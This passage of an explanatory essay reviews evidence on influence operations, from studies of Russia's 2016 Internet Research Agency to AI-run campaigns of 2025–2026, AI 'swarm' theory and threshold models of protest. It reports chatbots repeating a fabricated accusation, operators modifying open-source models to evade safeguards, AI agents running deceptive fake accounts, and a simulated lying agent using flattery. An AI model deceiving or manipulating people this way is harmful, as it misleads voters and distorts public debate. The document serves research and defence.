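*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) used a survey of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. They answered the same questions in October and November 2017. The researchers used Twitter's records to identify who had interacted with the agency's accounts, for example by liking a tweet or following someone who mentioned one. They then compared 44 people who first interacted with the accounts between the two rounds of the survey with 1,106 who did not.

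The study measured six outcomes. Two concerned feelings about the other party: how warmly people rated it, and whether they would mind working or socialising with its supporters or having one marry into the family. Two measured political ideology, and two were how many political accounts people followed and how many of those leaned their own way. None of the six changed significantly. Forty-four people are too few to reveal a modest effect, but analyses with more people gave the same result. People with one-sided networks and a strong interest in politics were the most likely to have interacted with the agency, so many may have had little room to become more partisan.

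For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 Americans three times between April and October 2016, asked them after the election how they had voted, and collected the tweets from every account they followed. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four of the agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most respondents saw fewer than that average, because 1 per cent of them accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. Strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many of the agency's posts as Democrats or independents.

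Eady and colleagues found no link between the presence of the agency's posts in respondents' feeds and changes in their positions on eight policy issues, their ideology or their view of how far apart the candidates were. For 17 of these 18 measures, they could rule out a relationship larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call small. They estimated that exposure had reduced Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from a reduction of 1.15 to an increase of 0.78. The smallest change that would have elected Clinton was a win in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where Trump's margins were about 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 points. The agency's Twitter posts are therefore very unlikely to have decided the election.

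Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*. The agency's English-language tweeting fell by 35 per cent on Russian holidays, which have no obvious connection with American politics. On those days, betting markets put the Democrats' chance of winning in 2016 about one percentage point higher. They thought this was consistent with successful interference. But they had only 15 holidays to study, and betting odds measure traders' expectations rather than how people voted. It is also hard to see why traders would react within a day to a drop in posts that most Twitter users rarely saw. The holidays had no detectable effect on the general mood of English-language tweets.

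### What the surveys could not see

Neither survey could have detected the rallies. Facebook had about 214 million American users, so even if all 62,500 people who promised to attend an event had gone, a random sample of 1,496 users would include fewer than one of them on average.

Both surveys covered only Twitter, although the agency's Instagram posts drew more than twice as many responses as its tweets. Eady and colleagues' estimates depend mainly on strong Republicans who were heavily exposed, whereas the committee found that the agency targeted no single group more than Black Americans. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about whether posts on Instagram or Facebook persuaded any Black voters to stay at home. Because the studies were correlational, they could also have missed a real effect.

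Bail and colleagues asked people how they felt about the other party, and their results count somewhat against the idea that the agency inflamed hostility between partisans. The biggest gap is that neither team asked respondents how angry they thought their own side was, or whether being Black, Christian or Texan had come to matter more to them. A page like Blacktivist could have changed both without changing anyone's positions on issues such as tariffs, but no one has shown that it did.

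Eady and colleagues suggested that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Many came to doubt that the 2016 result was legitimate, which meant doubting how other voters had made up their minds. If that is right, journalists and politicians produced much of the effect by publicizing the Internet Research Agency's activities.

### Which reading fits?

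The 2016 campaign gives qualified support to the claim that most messages in influence operations are not false. Most of the Internet Research Agency's links did not lead to unreliable sites, and most of the prayers it posted contained nothing to fact-check. The claim that emotion and identity influence people more than information does fits how the agency chose its audiences, but nobody has tested whether it also explains what those audiences did.

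The Houston counter-protest is the best evidence for the view that influence operations produce action and may leave opinions unchanged. The counter-protesters already opposed the message of the Heart of Texas event, and they said they would not have taken to the streets without it. But they may have needed only the information that an anti-Muslim rally would take place on Saturday at noon, which was true, since about a dozen people came. The evidence is thin because it rests on what participants told interviewers after learning of the Russian role, and it concerns about a hundred people on one afternoon. There is no comparable evidence for the agency's effect on the election.

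## What did AI influence operations of 2025 and 2026 try to change?

The Internet Research Agency needed hundreds of employees to pose as Americans. Operators can now use AI for much of that work, and since 2025 companies, journalists and researchers have exposed campaigns that do. Many of the best-documented campaigns tried to change beliefs about the world, often with invented events or experts. Others relied on patriotic images or large numbers of fake accounts. The public evidence of their success consists mostly of counts of views, articles and accounts, which measure how widely a message spread but not how it affected the people who saw it.

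### A false accusation in Texas

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated showed a man posing as a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, and falsely accusing him of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported on 21 October that the real Zyon Lewis, whom the man claimed to be, said he was not the person in the video.

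Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. In 2024, the group had made a very similar accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) notes that the operation has been publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence and describes another of its campaigns, which tried to undermine international trust in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves.

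The Texas video fits the traditional picture of disinformation because it made one false claim that a fact-checker could rate. It may also have disgusted viewers, but their disgust would have depended on that claim. Nobody knows how many of the 850,000 believed the claim.

Almost a day after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to users who asked about it, according to NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims. Google's AI search summary also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the matter. This can happen when a story is so new that no reliable source has written about it yet. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and used to run the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them.

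Researchers at Clemson University have tried to measure the effect of the group's invented stories. Two of them, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, explained their method in Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026). They followed 11 false stories from 2023 to 2025 about corruption and extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, including a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti, and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery for his wife. Each story contained a word that people had hardly ever used about Zelenskyy, such as "yacht", so the team could measure what share of the X posts mentioning him also used that word before and after the story appeared. On average, a story accounted for about 8 per cent of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X in the week after its release.

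Linvill thinks the Russians wanted to change what people talk about more than what they think. Policymakers who see the talk may then assume that the public believes it. If Linvill is right, a false story about a yacht can give policymakers a false belief about voters as a group, even if few people believe the story. But the 8 per cent includes posts that mocked or debunked the story, as well as posts by the influencers whom the Russians used to launch it. The study does not show that any policymaker misjudged what the public believed. The 11 stories were also unusually well documented, and stories that flopped are less likely to be documented.

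### False experts and false journalists

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* exposed two campaigns that tried to gain the credibility of researchers and reporters. OpenAI called them Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines.

Dark Clark was a Russian operation in Latin America that mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It also seems to have tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its front was the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. They did research in good faith and produced much of what the centre published.

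The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, but also to create fake leaked documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they ran the centre through an invented woman, Mia Clark. In one report they claimed to have used an email address faked to look like a regional education authority's. OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of a six-step scale of how far operations have spread, and had never before disrupted one at that level.

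The Iranian operators behind Bogus Bylines invented seven Western journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They published more articles under these names after the war between the United States and Iran began. They used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to editors. Real news outlets ran nearly 100 of these articles, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). The operators also posted comments in bulk.

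NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, when OpenAI compared the campaigns the two sets of operators had described, placing stories in established media seemed to reach more people than using fake social media accounts. This fits poorly with the idea that a forged crowd is an operator's most powerful tool, although reach is only part of the matter. A newspaper article can tell a reader about Ukraine but gives little sign of what the neighbours think. The operators also had a reason to exaggerate when they told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their stories and that one campaign had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament.

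The forged leaks were plainly false, but much of the other deception in these two operations concerned who was speaking. An article by an invented journalist can contain accurate facts and an opinion that many real journalists hold. The centre's employees, like the American activists whom the Internet Research Agency paid in 2016, were sincere but wrong about whom they were serving.

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found that the company's models had not brought such campaigns a significantly larger audience. Dark Clark's Category 5 rating two years later may not mean that AI has since made operations more effective. The operation depended on real employees and real news outlets, while ChatGPT wrote much of the paperwork, so it might have spread just as far without ChatGPT.

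Other operators have also set up false institutions:

- Russian ChatGPT accounts promoted the "International Burke Institute", which called itself an expert community based in Israel, as OpenAI reported in August 2026.
- A marketing firm working for the Israeli government created an American think tank called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. It published more than 100 unsigned reports in little more than a week, according to Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*.
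- Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions, contain plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and sham think tanks in several languages. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, report that the firm called the plan Project 2026.

The Hanover reports and the Russian reference sites seem to have been aimed at search engines and AI assistants as much as at human readers. This tactic could change beliefs about the world without appealing to any group, because someone who asks a chatbot about a war gets an answer without seeing other people endorse it.

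### Appeals to the nation

In December 2025, Polish officials complained to the European Commission about TikTok videos in which AI-generated young women urged Poland to leave the EU, and blamed Russia for them. The call to leave was an opinion, but the videos were deceptive because the women did not exist. The videos appealed to group identity and falsely suggested that leaving the EU was popular among patriotic young Poles. The complaint does not show that either tactic influenced viewers.

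Ethiopia is a clearer example of an appeal to national identity. The country is landlocked, and its government wants access to the Red Sea. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of risks in Africa, describes AI-generated images, videos, voices and music that promote this ambition on X and TikTok. Former government officials and pro-government accounts spread some of this material. A song about regaining the sea can stir pride or longing without making a claim that fact-checkers could test.

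This campaign was only partly covert, since some of the people spreading it openly sided with the government. It also built on earlier work by people. During the civil war of 2020 to 2022, the government and its supporters used Twitter to portray the Tigray People's Liberation Front as a threat to the country's existence and Western criticism as neo-colonial. Ethiopians abroad repeated the messages. The government has since organised a "media army" and paid activists and influencers. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could make this network cheaper to run and help it adapt messages for speakers of Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and English. They give no figure for how many Ethiopians the Red Sea material reached or influenced.

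### What creators say they want

For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) asked 72 people who make political material with AI, or try to counter it, what the material was for. The 35 people they interviewed in Taiwan, around the January 2024 election, were all "defenders", their term for people such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. The 37 they interviewed in India, just after the national election that June, also included political consultants, influencers and advertisers.

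The researchers concluded that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor the main way it had an impact. They reserve the word "deepfake" for material that attacks someone and hides its use of AI, and participants had seen less of it than they had expected. Indian creators more often made flattering images that were obviously artificial, such as pictures of the prime minister, Narendra Modi, with religious symbols. Candidates also authorised AI versions of themselves to give speeches in languages the candidates did not speak, and some users made parodies of politicians.

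Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, deliberately made one candidate's picture look like a cartoon. He said that people who understand the picture's story "do not care whether the image is real". The creators also had practical reasons to be open, since deceptive images could bring defamation charges and an influencer caught lying could lose work. Anonymous troll groups and operators abroad face little risk of either.

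Some creators used AI to adapt material to a particular group, including one who tailored a video to the caste and occupation of its intended viewers. Daepp and colleagues also cite "All Eyes on Reasi", an Indian version of the "All Eyes on Rafah" picture, which spread after an attack on Hindu pilgrims in Jammu and Kashmir in June 2024. It kept the original's appeal to shared emotion but directed it at a different group.

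In Taiwan, defenders worried most about what Daepp and colleagues call distortion, which means making some stories seem more common than they are and crowding out others. One wave of posts followed a government alert whose English version mistakenly reported a missile when China had launched a satellite. Operators used AI to write the same message in many different ways, a method called AIPasta after the "copypasta" of identical posts. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared this to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with so many requests that real visitors cannot get in. An Indian influencer said the variety helps posts get past fact-checkers.

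The study supports the content reading, that most messages are not false, but only for some kinds of operator. The interviewees were mostly experts or members of elites, and the lead researchers came from outside both countries. Nobody interviewed creators in Taiwan, so the evidence about their motives comes from their opponents. The Indian creators had a reason to describe their work as persuasion, since admitting to deception could have damaged their business. The interviews also show only what people said they were trying to do, not whether it worked. A consultant with a reputation to protect may behave very differently from Storm-1516. Distortion also involves deception when it relies on synthetic consensus.

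### Accounts that run themselves

In September 2026, the New York Times traced networks of fake accounts to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. The accounts were run by AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks without constant instructions. According to the Jerusalem Post's (2026) summary of the investigation, hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating their messages.

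The operators altered open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, to evade safeguards. When operators use ChatGPT, OpenAI can read their requests and ban their accounts, but no company can do this when they run a model on their own computers.

One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, ahead of the Israeli elections. Maor Sellek, one of its founders, said the firm was doing defensive research into how people could misuse such models and does not run influence campaigns. By his account, IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts for its agents, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement and had little success. Posting on both sides fits Sellek's explanation, but it would also fit an attempt to inflame an argument, as when the Internet Research Agency promoted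 rallies for and against Donald Trump. Israelinfo (2026), a Russian-language news site, also describes the attempts that US intelligence noticed as still crude.

Leaked documents suggest that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, has more ambitious plans. It appears to have used generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Researchers who studied the documents said on a podcast by Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, that GoLaxy's "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of people and creates lasting fake identities. If it works as described, it could pick out people like Ruth and give them fake companions who know personal details such as their bad knees. But a company's own documents are likely to exaggerate what its product can do,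 so they are weak evidence of what the system achieved.

### Were these AI swarms?

Schroeder and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous AI swarms conducting influence operations at scale. This seems to contradict the New York Times findings from the month before. The two are compatible if "autonomous" can describe different amounts of independence, and Schroeder and colleagues offer a scale with four levels:

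1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. Many accounts with different identities spread coordinated messages, but people still largely direct them.
3. Agents respond to how audiences react, change messages or targets, and coordinate across accounts with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and share out new tasks among themselves.

Dark Clark's use of ChatGPT belongs mostly on the first level or below it, since writing a report to one's boss does not produce propaganda. The agents in the New York Times investigation went beyond the first level and were probably near the third, because they worked without constant instructions. To count as a swarm, they would also have to adapt and keep lasting identities or roles. The published descriptions cover opening accounts and posting in more detail than learning from replies. In August 2026, Meta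 reported signs of movement in that direction, describing AI inside automated systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention".

The other difference is scale. Nine in ten of IntelEye's accounts did not work, and the rest achieved little. The New York Times found working examples of automation, but Schroeder and colleagues doubt that anyone has yet shown a complete, self-directing system operating widely.

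They expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come first. A language model can supply volume and translation, while human operators know the place and have accounts that others trust. This seems especially likely in Africa, because language models perform much worse in many African languages than in English. Operators can get around this weakness by writing in French or English or by hiring local people. It also hinders defenders, because software that handles a language badly will miss coordinated posts in it.

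Schroeder and colleagues chose Mali as an example because they thought harm was especially likely there. The army, Tuareg-led movements, jihadists and foreign governments already compete online with stories about sovereignty and betrayal. Citizens report much of the fighting themselves, often from accounts that nobody can confirm. In one survey, about 68 per cent of journalists and other media workers feared censorship or censored themselves. An AI swarm could imitate the citizen reporters and make one side's anger look like the whole country's. This is a forecast, and the researchers do not report that a swarm has operated in Mali.

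Only about 36 per cent of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide, which limits how many a swarm could reach directly. But internet users there include many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders who shape national debate. If they mistake a fabricated majority on X for public opinion, they may spread that false impression by radio to people who have never seen the posts. In Linvill's explanation of the Zelenskyy stories, people make much the same mistake.

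### Evidence of effects

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) concludes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they change public opinion is still uncertain. Much of the documented use is behind the scenes. Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, and a former editor of the Russian state outlet Sputnik in Moldova used it to write articles. A state funeral is a chance to get a whole nation to grieve together in public, so planning the funeral may have had more to do with collective emotion than many fake posts do.

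Some evidence supports DiResta's point about quantity. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the one by Daepp and colleagues, examined a Russia-linked propaganda site that adopted AI. The site then published more articles, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. The operators could therefore produce more for the same money, but this does not mean that readers were persuaded.

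Evidence about joint plans is weaker still. The cases from these two years include no equivalent of the Houston rallies. The Polish videos called for a political change but did not give people a time and place to meet. The Ethiopian material sought support for a national ambition, which people can give without gathering. On this evidence, AI has made it easier to appeal to identity and to imitate a crowd, but nobody has shown that an AI operation brought a real crowd together.

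### The operations that nobody caught

These cases are known because someone caught the operators or leaked their documents, so they are not a representative sample. Each investigator also sees only some of the activity. OpenAI can observe people who use its own models, but operators move between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, exposed by Anthropic, that was run by an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Companies also have an interest in publishing cases that they stopped.

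Politics also affects which operations are exposed. Most of the exposed operations came from Russia, China or Iran, and the investigators were mostly American. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reported that the US military wanted machine-learning technology for overseas propaganda campaigns, to suppress "dissenting arguments". If it has run such campaigns, they are less likely to appear in an American company's list of threats. Even the campaigns that investigators are watching can be hard to identify. Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that all three countries had used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan campaigns, but that it was unclear whether they were using the same tactics on the midterms.

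The bias probably makes falsehood look more common than it is. A fabricated accusation against a candidate attracts fact-checkers within hours, and the candidate has every reason to deny it. Nobody has a similar reason to investigate forty accounts that post accurate news and sad memories about a closed factory. Clumsy operations are also easier to catch than skilful ones, so the low success rates of known operations may be misleading. The known cases show which methods operators have tried, but because no one knows how many operations went unnoticed, they cannot show what proportion of campaigns rely on lies or how well the undetected ones work.

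## How could fake accounts run by AI create a sense of shared purpose?

Researchers have a theory of what a self-directing AI swarm could do to a community, but nobody has yet shown one at work on a large scale. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) defines a swarm by five capabilities: lasting identities, coordination, adaptation, little need for human supervision, and the ability to operate on several platforms at once. Its agents remember past exchanges and vary their tone and content while working towards a common objective. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated a message on a fixed schedule to make it look popular. An account in a swarm could ask someone about her knee in March and follow up on her answer in June.

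These capabilities would make synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree, more convincing.

### From apparent agreement to a changed group

Schroeder and colleagues propose how this illusion could lead to lasting changes in a group. First, a swarm plants the same opinion in communities that have little contact with each other. A resident who hears from former workers, shopkeepers and churchgoers that nobody can trust the council will probably conclude that people who disagree about most things agree about this. People then adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to the evidence, and spread the opinion themselves. By then many of the people voicing the opinion are real, and it might survive the removal of the fake accounts.

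Because the agents can post around the clock for as long as the operator likes, they could also gradually change a community's language, symbols and identity. Suppose several accounts in the town's online groups start calling the people who lost their jobs "gate families", and former workers pick up the phrase. Residents who had thought of themselves as parents or football supporters would then have a new name for what they have in common, which would also set them apart from everyone else.

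A swarm could instead keep groups apart by giving each community its own version of events in its own style. Schroeder and colleagues call all these pathways conditional, because platforms, advertisers and governments could weaken or strengthen them. The experiments on outrage support the start of the path by showing that people misjudge how angry their own group is. For the change in identity, however, the article cites only general research on how machines affect culture, and no case in which a swarm changed how a community sees itself.

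The article also suggests that swarms might prompt people to act by working from the edges of a social network, where mobilization often begins. Sociologists have a well-known model of how a few people could lead many others to act.

### How three fake accounts could move a hundred people

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. The threshold is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Rioting is safer in a large crowd, for example, because the police are less likely to arrest any one rioter. Someone who would riot alone has a threshold of zero, while cautious people may wait until nearly everyone has joined.

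Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, meaning the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would have ended with one rioter. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

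By the same arithmetic, a few fake accounts could set off a protest. Suppose 100 residents have thresholds from 3 to 102, meaning that the least cautious will join a protest after seeing 3 others join, the next after seeing 4, and the most cautious after seeing 102. On their own, none of them would join. An operator then adds three fake accounts that say they are going. The resident with threshold 3 joins, which makes four visible participants, so the resident with threshold 4 joins too. This continues until all 100 have joined, the last after seeing three fake participants and 99 real ones.

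Now suppose the resident with threshold 10 needs 11 instead. The three fake accounts still bring in the residents with thresholds from 3 to 9. That makes ten visible participants, seven of them real, and none of the remaining residents will join for ten. A fourth fake account would raise the count to 11 and bring in all the others.

Granovetter also wrote the process as an equation. If F(x) is the number of people with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) is the number who have joined by step t, then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. With *s* fake participants, it becomes r(t + 1) = F[r(t) + s]. The process stops when r no longer changes. In the altered town, F(7 + 3) is 7, so it stops at seven people.

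| Residents' thresholds | Fake participants | Residents who join |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 and so on to 102 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5 and so on to 102 | 3 | 100 |
| The same, but with 11 in place of 10 | 3 | 7 |
| The same, but with 11 in place of 10 | 4 | 100 |
| 50 for everyone | 49 | 0 |
| 50 for everyone | 50 | 100 |

A few fake participants therefore have a large effect only where real people already differ in how many others they need to see before joining, so that each person who joins is enough to bring in another. If everyone needs to see fifty others, the operator has to fake all fifty. The operator did not create these differences and probably can't see them, because a survey would hardly distinguish the town where everyone joins from the one where seven people do. For the same reason, investigators cannot infer from a large turnout that an operation made people care more, or from a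 small one that people did not care.

Real people do not follow their thresholds so exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each simulated person a small chance of joining too early or holding back too long. They simulated many groups of 100 people whose thresholds averaged 25. With exact thresholds, nearly everyone took part in about a quarter of the groups, and the other groups stalled. With slight randomness, all the groups eventually reached full participation, because someone happened to join early and brought the count up to the next person's threshold. Randomness could also lead someone to go first in a group where nobody had been willing to. If towns work like this, three fake accounts that set off a protest might only have hastened one that would have happened anyway.

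The operator's fake participants also cannot stand at the gates. On Saturday, each of the 100 residents would see 99 others. The three who need to see 100 or more would go home, leaving 97 people who each see 96 others, and then three more would leave. If people followed their thresholds exactly, this would continue until everyone had left. A real crowd would probably shrink less, since people who have paid for the bus and met their friends have less reason to leave.

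Even a successful cascade may not create a shared purpose. People in Granovetter's model join because of how many others have joined, and he noted that two people with the same threshold may have different politics. The model also does not explain where thresholds come from. Anger may lower them, so emotional messages and fake numbers could reinforce each other.

### Simulated communities

Researchers can't easily release a swarm into a real town, so they mostly study artificial communities. In *Are social bots a real threat?*, Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) simulated a network with sharply divided opinions. Its members followed the spiral of silence, a theory that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their opinion look rarer and silences others who share it. Bots that made up 2 to 4 per cent of the network could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two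 out of three cases, depending on their position and on how densely the network was connected. In the factory town, residents who trust the council might stop saying so. Discouraging people from speaking may be easier than getting them to march, because they don't have to do anything. But the simulated people fell silent because the researchers had programmed them to, even if the rules were based on studies of how individuals behave.

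Language models let researchers run simulations without writing such rules. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) told ten agents to promote a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary agents, half of whom leaned towards the campaign's views and half against them. In one version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they regularly proposed and voted on strategies. The researchers ran each version three times.

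When the campaign agents knew only their goal, their posts already scored 0.89 on a similarity measure where 1 means the same content, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary agents. The score rose only slightly when they knew their teammates (0.90) or voted (0.91). Knowing their teammates also raised the proportion of their re-shares that went to one another from 82 to 96 per cent, and voting raised it to 94 per cent. The agents therefore needed little instruction to act together, although ten agents with the same assignment are bound to write alike.

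The campaign mostly prompted agents already inclined to join. Among sympathetic agents who took up the hashtag, over 80 per cent did so after seeing no more than ten campaign posts, while opponents needed many more. When the campaign agents were better organised, ordinary agents shared each campaign post 1.19 times on average, up from 0.75, but they did not comment more, and the campaign's audience did not become more varied.

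Synthetic consensus should work because a message seems to come from many people. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) tested whether the number of sources matters when the message appears equally often. The study ran 448 simulations, each with 12 ordinary agents. In some, one hostile account made an argument in every round. In others, four hostile accounts took turns, so each agent still saw one hostile post per round. On a scale from −3 to 3, the four accounts moved opinions 0.06 points further than the single account when the agents ran on smaller language models, and 0.04 points less when they ran on larger ones. Both differences could be due to chance. This counts against the idea that extra accounts persuade just by being more numerous. But each agent saw one hostile post beside four ordinary ones, so it never faced an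 apparent majority, which is what synthetic consensus is meant to produce.

Where people direct their attention may matter more than the number of accounts. Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, put one agent that always lied among 49 others that were honest to varying degrees. The agents gossiped about each other's honesty and revised their opinions by rules of probability. The liar praised itself to groups and privately flattered dishonest agents, who tended to praise it in return. In networks made up of small, overlapping circles, as human friendships often are, its reputation for honesty often passed 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the other agents picked topics at random instead of returning to familiar ones, its reputation fell to about 0.1, because it had relied on agents in small circles repeatedly confirming what it told them.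 The study tested only one liar, but a swarm of fake accounts could supply some of that confirmation itself.

Ha, Olsson and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to real data in *Dynamics of collective minds in online communities*. They use "collective mind" to mean a map of the topics a community discusses and how closely it connects them, along with the processes that change the map. This is different from the kind of group mind that Searle rejected. They fitted their model to more than 400 million comments posted over 11 years on five American news sites, from the left-wing *Mother Jones* to the far-right *Gateway Pundit*. In the model, news prompts comments, comments strengthen the links between topics that come up together, and those links affect which stories editors publish next.

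Ha and colleagues then added trolls who posted about one topic whatever the news was. The topic became more common in the comments and then in the news itself, because editors in the model respond to what readers discuss. The effect outlasted the trolls, especially in communities that were slow to forget and whose editors paid most attention to readers' existing interests. Ordinary users could counter the trolls by posting more about the actual news, but their effort had to be much stronger than the trolls', and starting early helped. Even then, the community moved to a new pattern of discussion instead of returning to its old one.

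The comments make the model's everyday behaviour realistic, but the trolls and their effects are simulated, and the trolls are not AI. The model also tracks the topics a community discusses, not its feelings or plans. A community that talks more about vaccines might be angrier, more united, or just more interested in vaccines.

### Would real people follow?

Researchers who use simulated agents generally acknowledge that the agents are not people. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which simulates group discussions with language models, warns against treating its results as direct evidence about human groups. Usman and Williamson note that their simulation leaves out human emotion and long-term relationships, and a sense of shared purpose probably depends on both.

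Real people may also ignore fake members. Few Americans saw much of the Russian agency's Twitter output in 2016, and the Facebook reminders worked through close friends, not strangers. Schroeder and colleagues think the cost and slowness of human operators partly limited the Russian campaign. Faster and cheaper posting would help a swarm reach more people, but it would not make them care what its accounts thought. Lasting identities are a better answer to the sceptics because they would let accounts build friendships, but nobody has shown AI accounts doing this across a whole community.

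Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people in groups of 24 with varying numbers of AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, members paired off at random, described the same abstract shape, and then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The groups gradually settled on a common way of describing the shape. With three agents, the final descriptions were 8 per cent more alike than in groups without agents, and the agents seem to have adapted to the people. With eight agents, agreement was 23 per cent lower than without any. With 18, agreement recovered, but the groups described the shape as the agents did, listing triangles and squares, whereas people on their own tended to see something like a sitting rabbit.

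People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI, except in groups where most members were agents. People in those groups were also less happy with the final description, so Chen and colleagues think they were conforming more than agreeing. The experiment shows that artificial members can change a human group's language without arguing for anything. But three agents did not take over a group's language, and an operator seeking the same result might have to fill most of a chat, as in Ruth's case. The experiment also had no political or emotional content, and the agents were not trying to manipulate anyone. The groups with 18 agents had only six people each.

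Accounts that most people ignore could still have an indirect effect. *The strength of weak bots* describes a model in which bots may succeed because their direct influence is limited. If a bot changes someone's opinion only slightly, that person stays close enough to their friends' opinions to keep influencing those friends.

Fake members could also make it harder for real people to act together. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to lose trust in online accounts as they learn how many are fake, and to mistake some real users for bots. Suppose Granovetter's 100 people were organising online, and each assumed that half of the participants they saw were fake. The person with threshold 1 would see one participant, count only half a person, and stay at home, so a protest that would have drawn all 100 people would draw only one. An operator who wanted to keep people at home might therefore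 be glad to have the fake accounts exposed.

### Real people, borrowed words

Operators who are strangers to their audience can recruit people the audience already knows. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which real, verified people post messages that AI has written for them. An organiser uses an app to send participants an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. A language model writes a version to suit each participant's background and style, which the participant approves and posts. Friends and colleagues see many people they know apparently reaching the same opinion in their own words.

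One such tool, the app Act.IL, organised volunteers to spread political messages together until 2022. A newer platform, LogiVote, generates unique comments for users to post from their own accounts and has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Kunst and colleagues do not claim to know how much such campaigns change public opinion.

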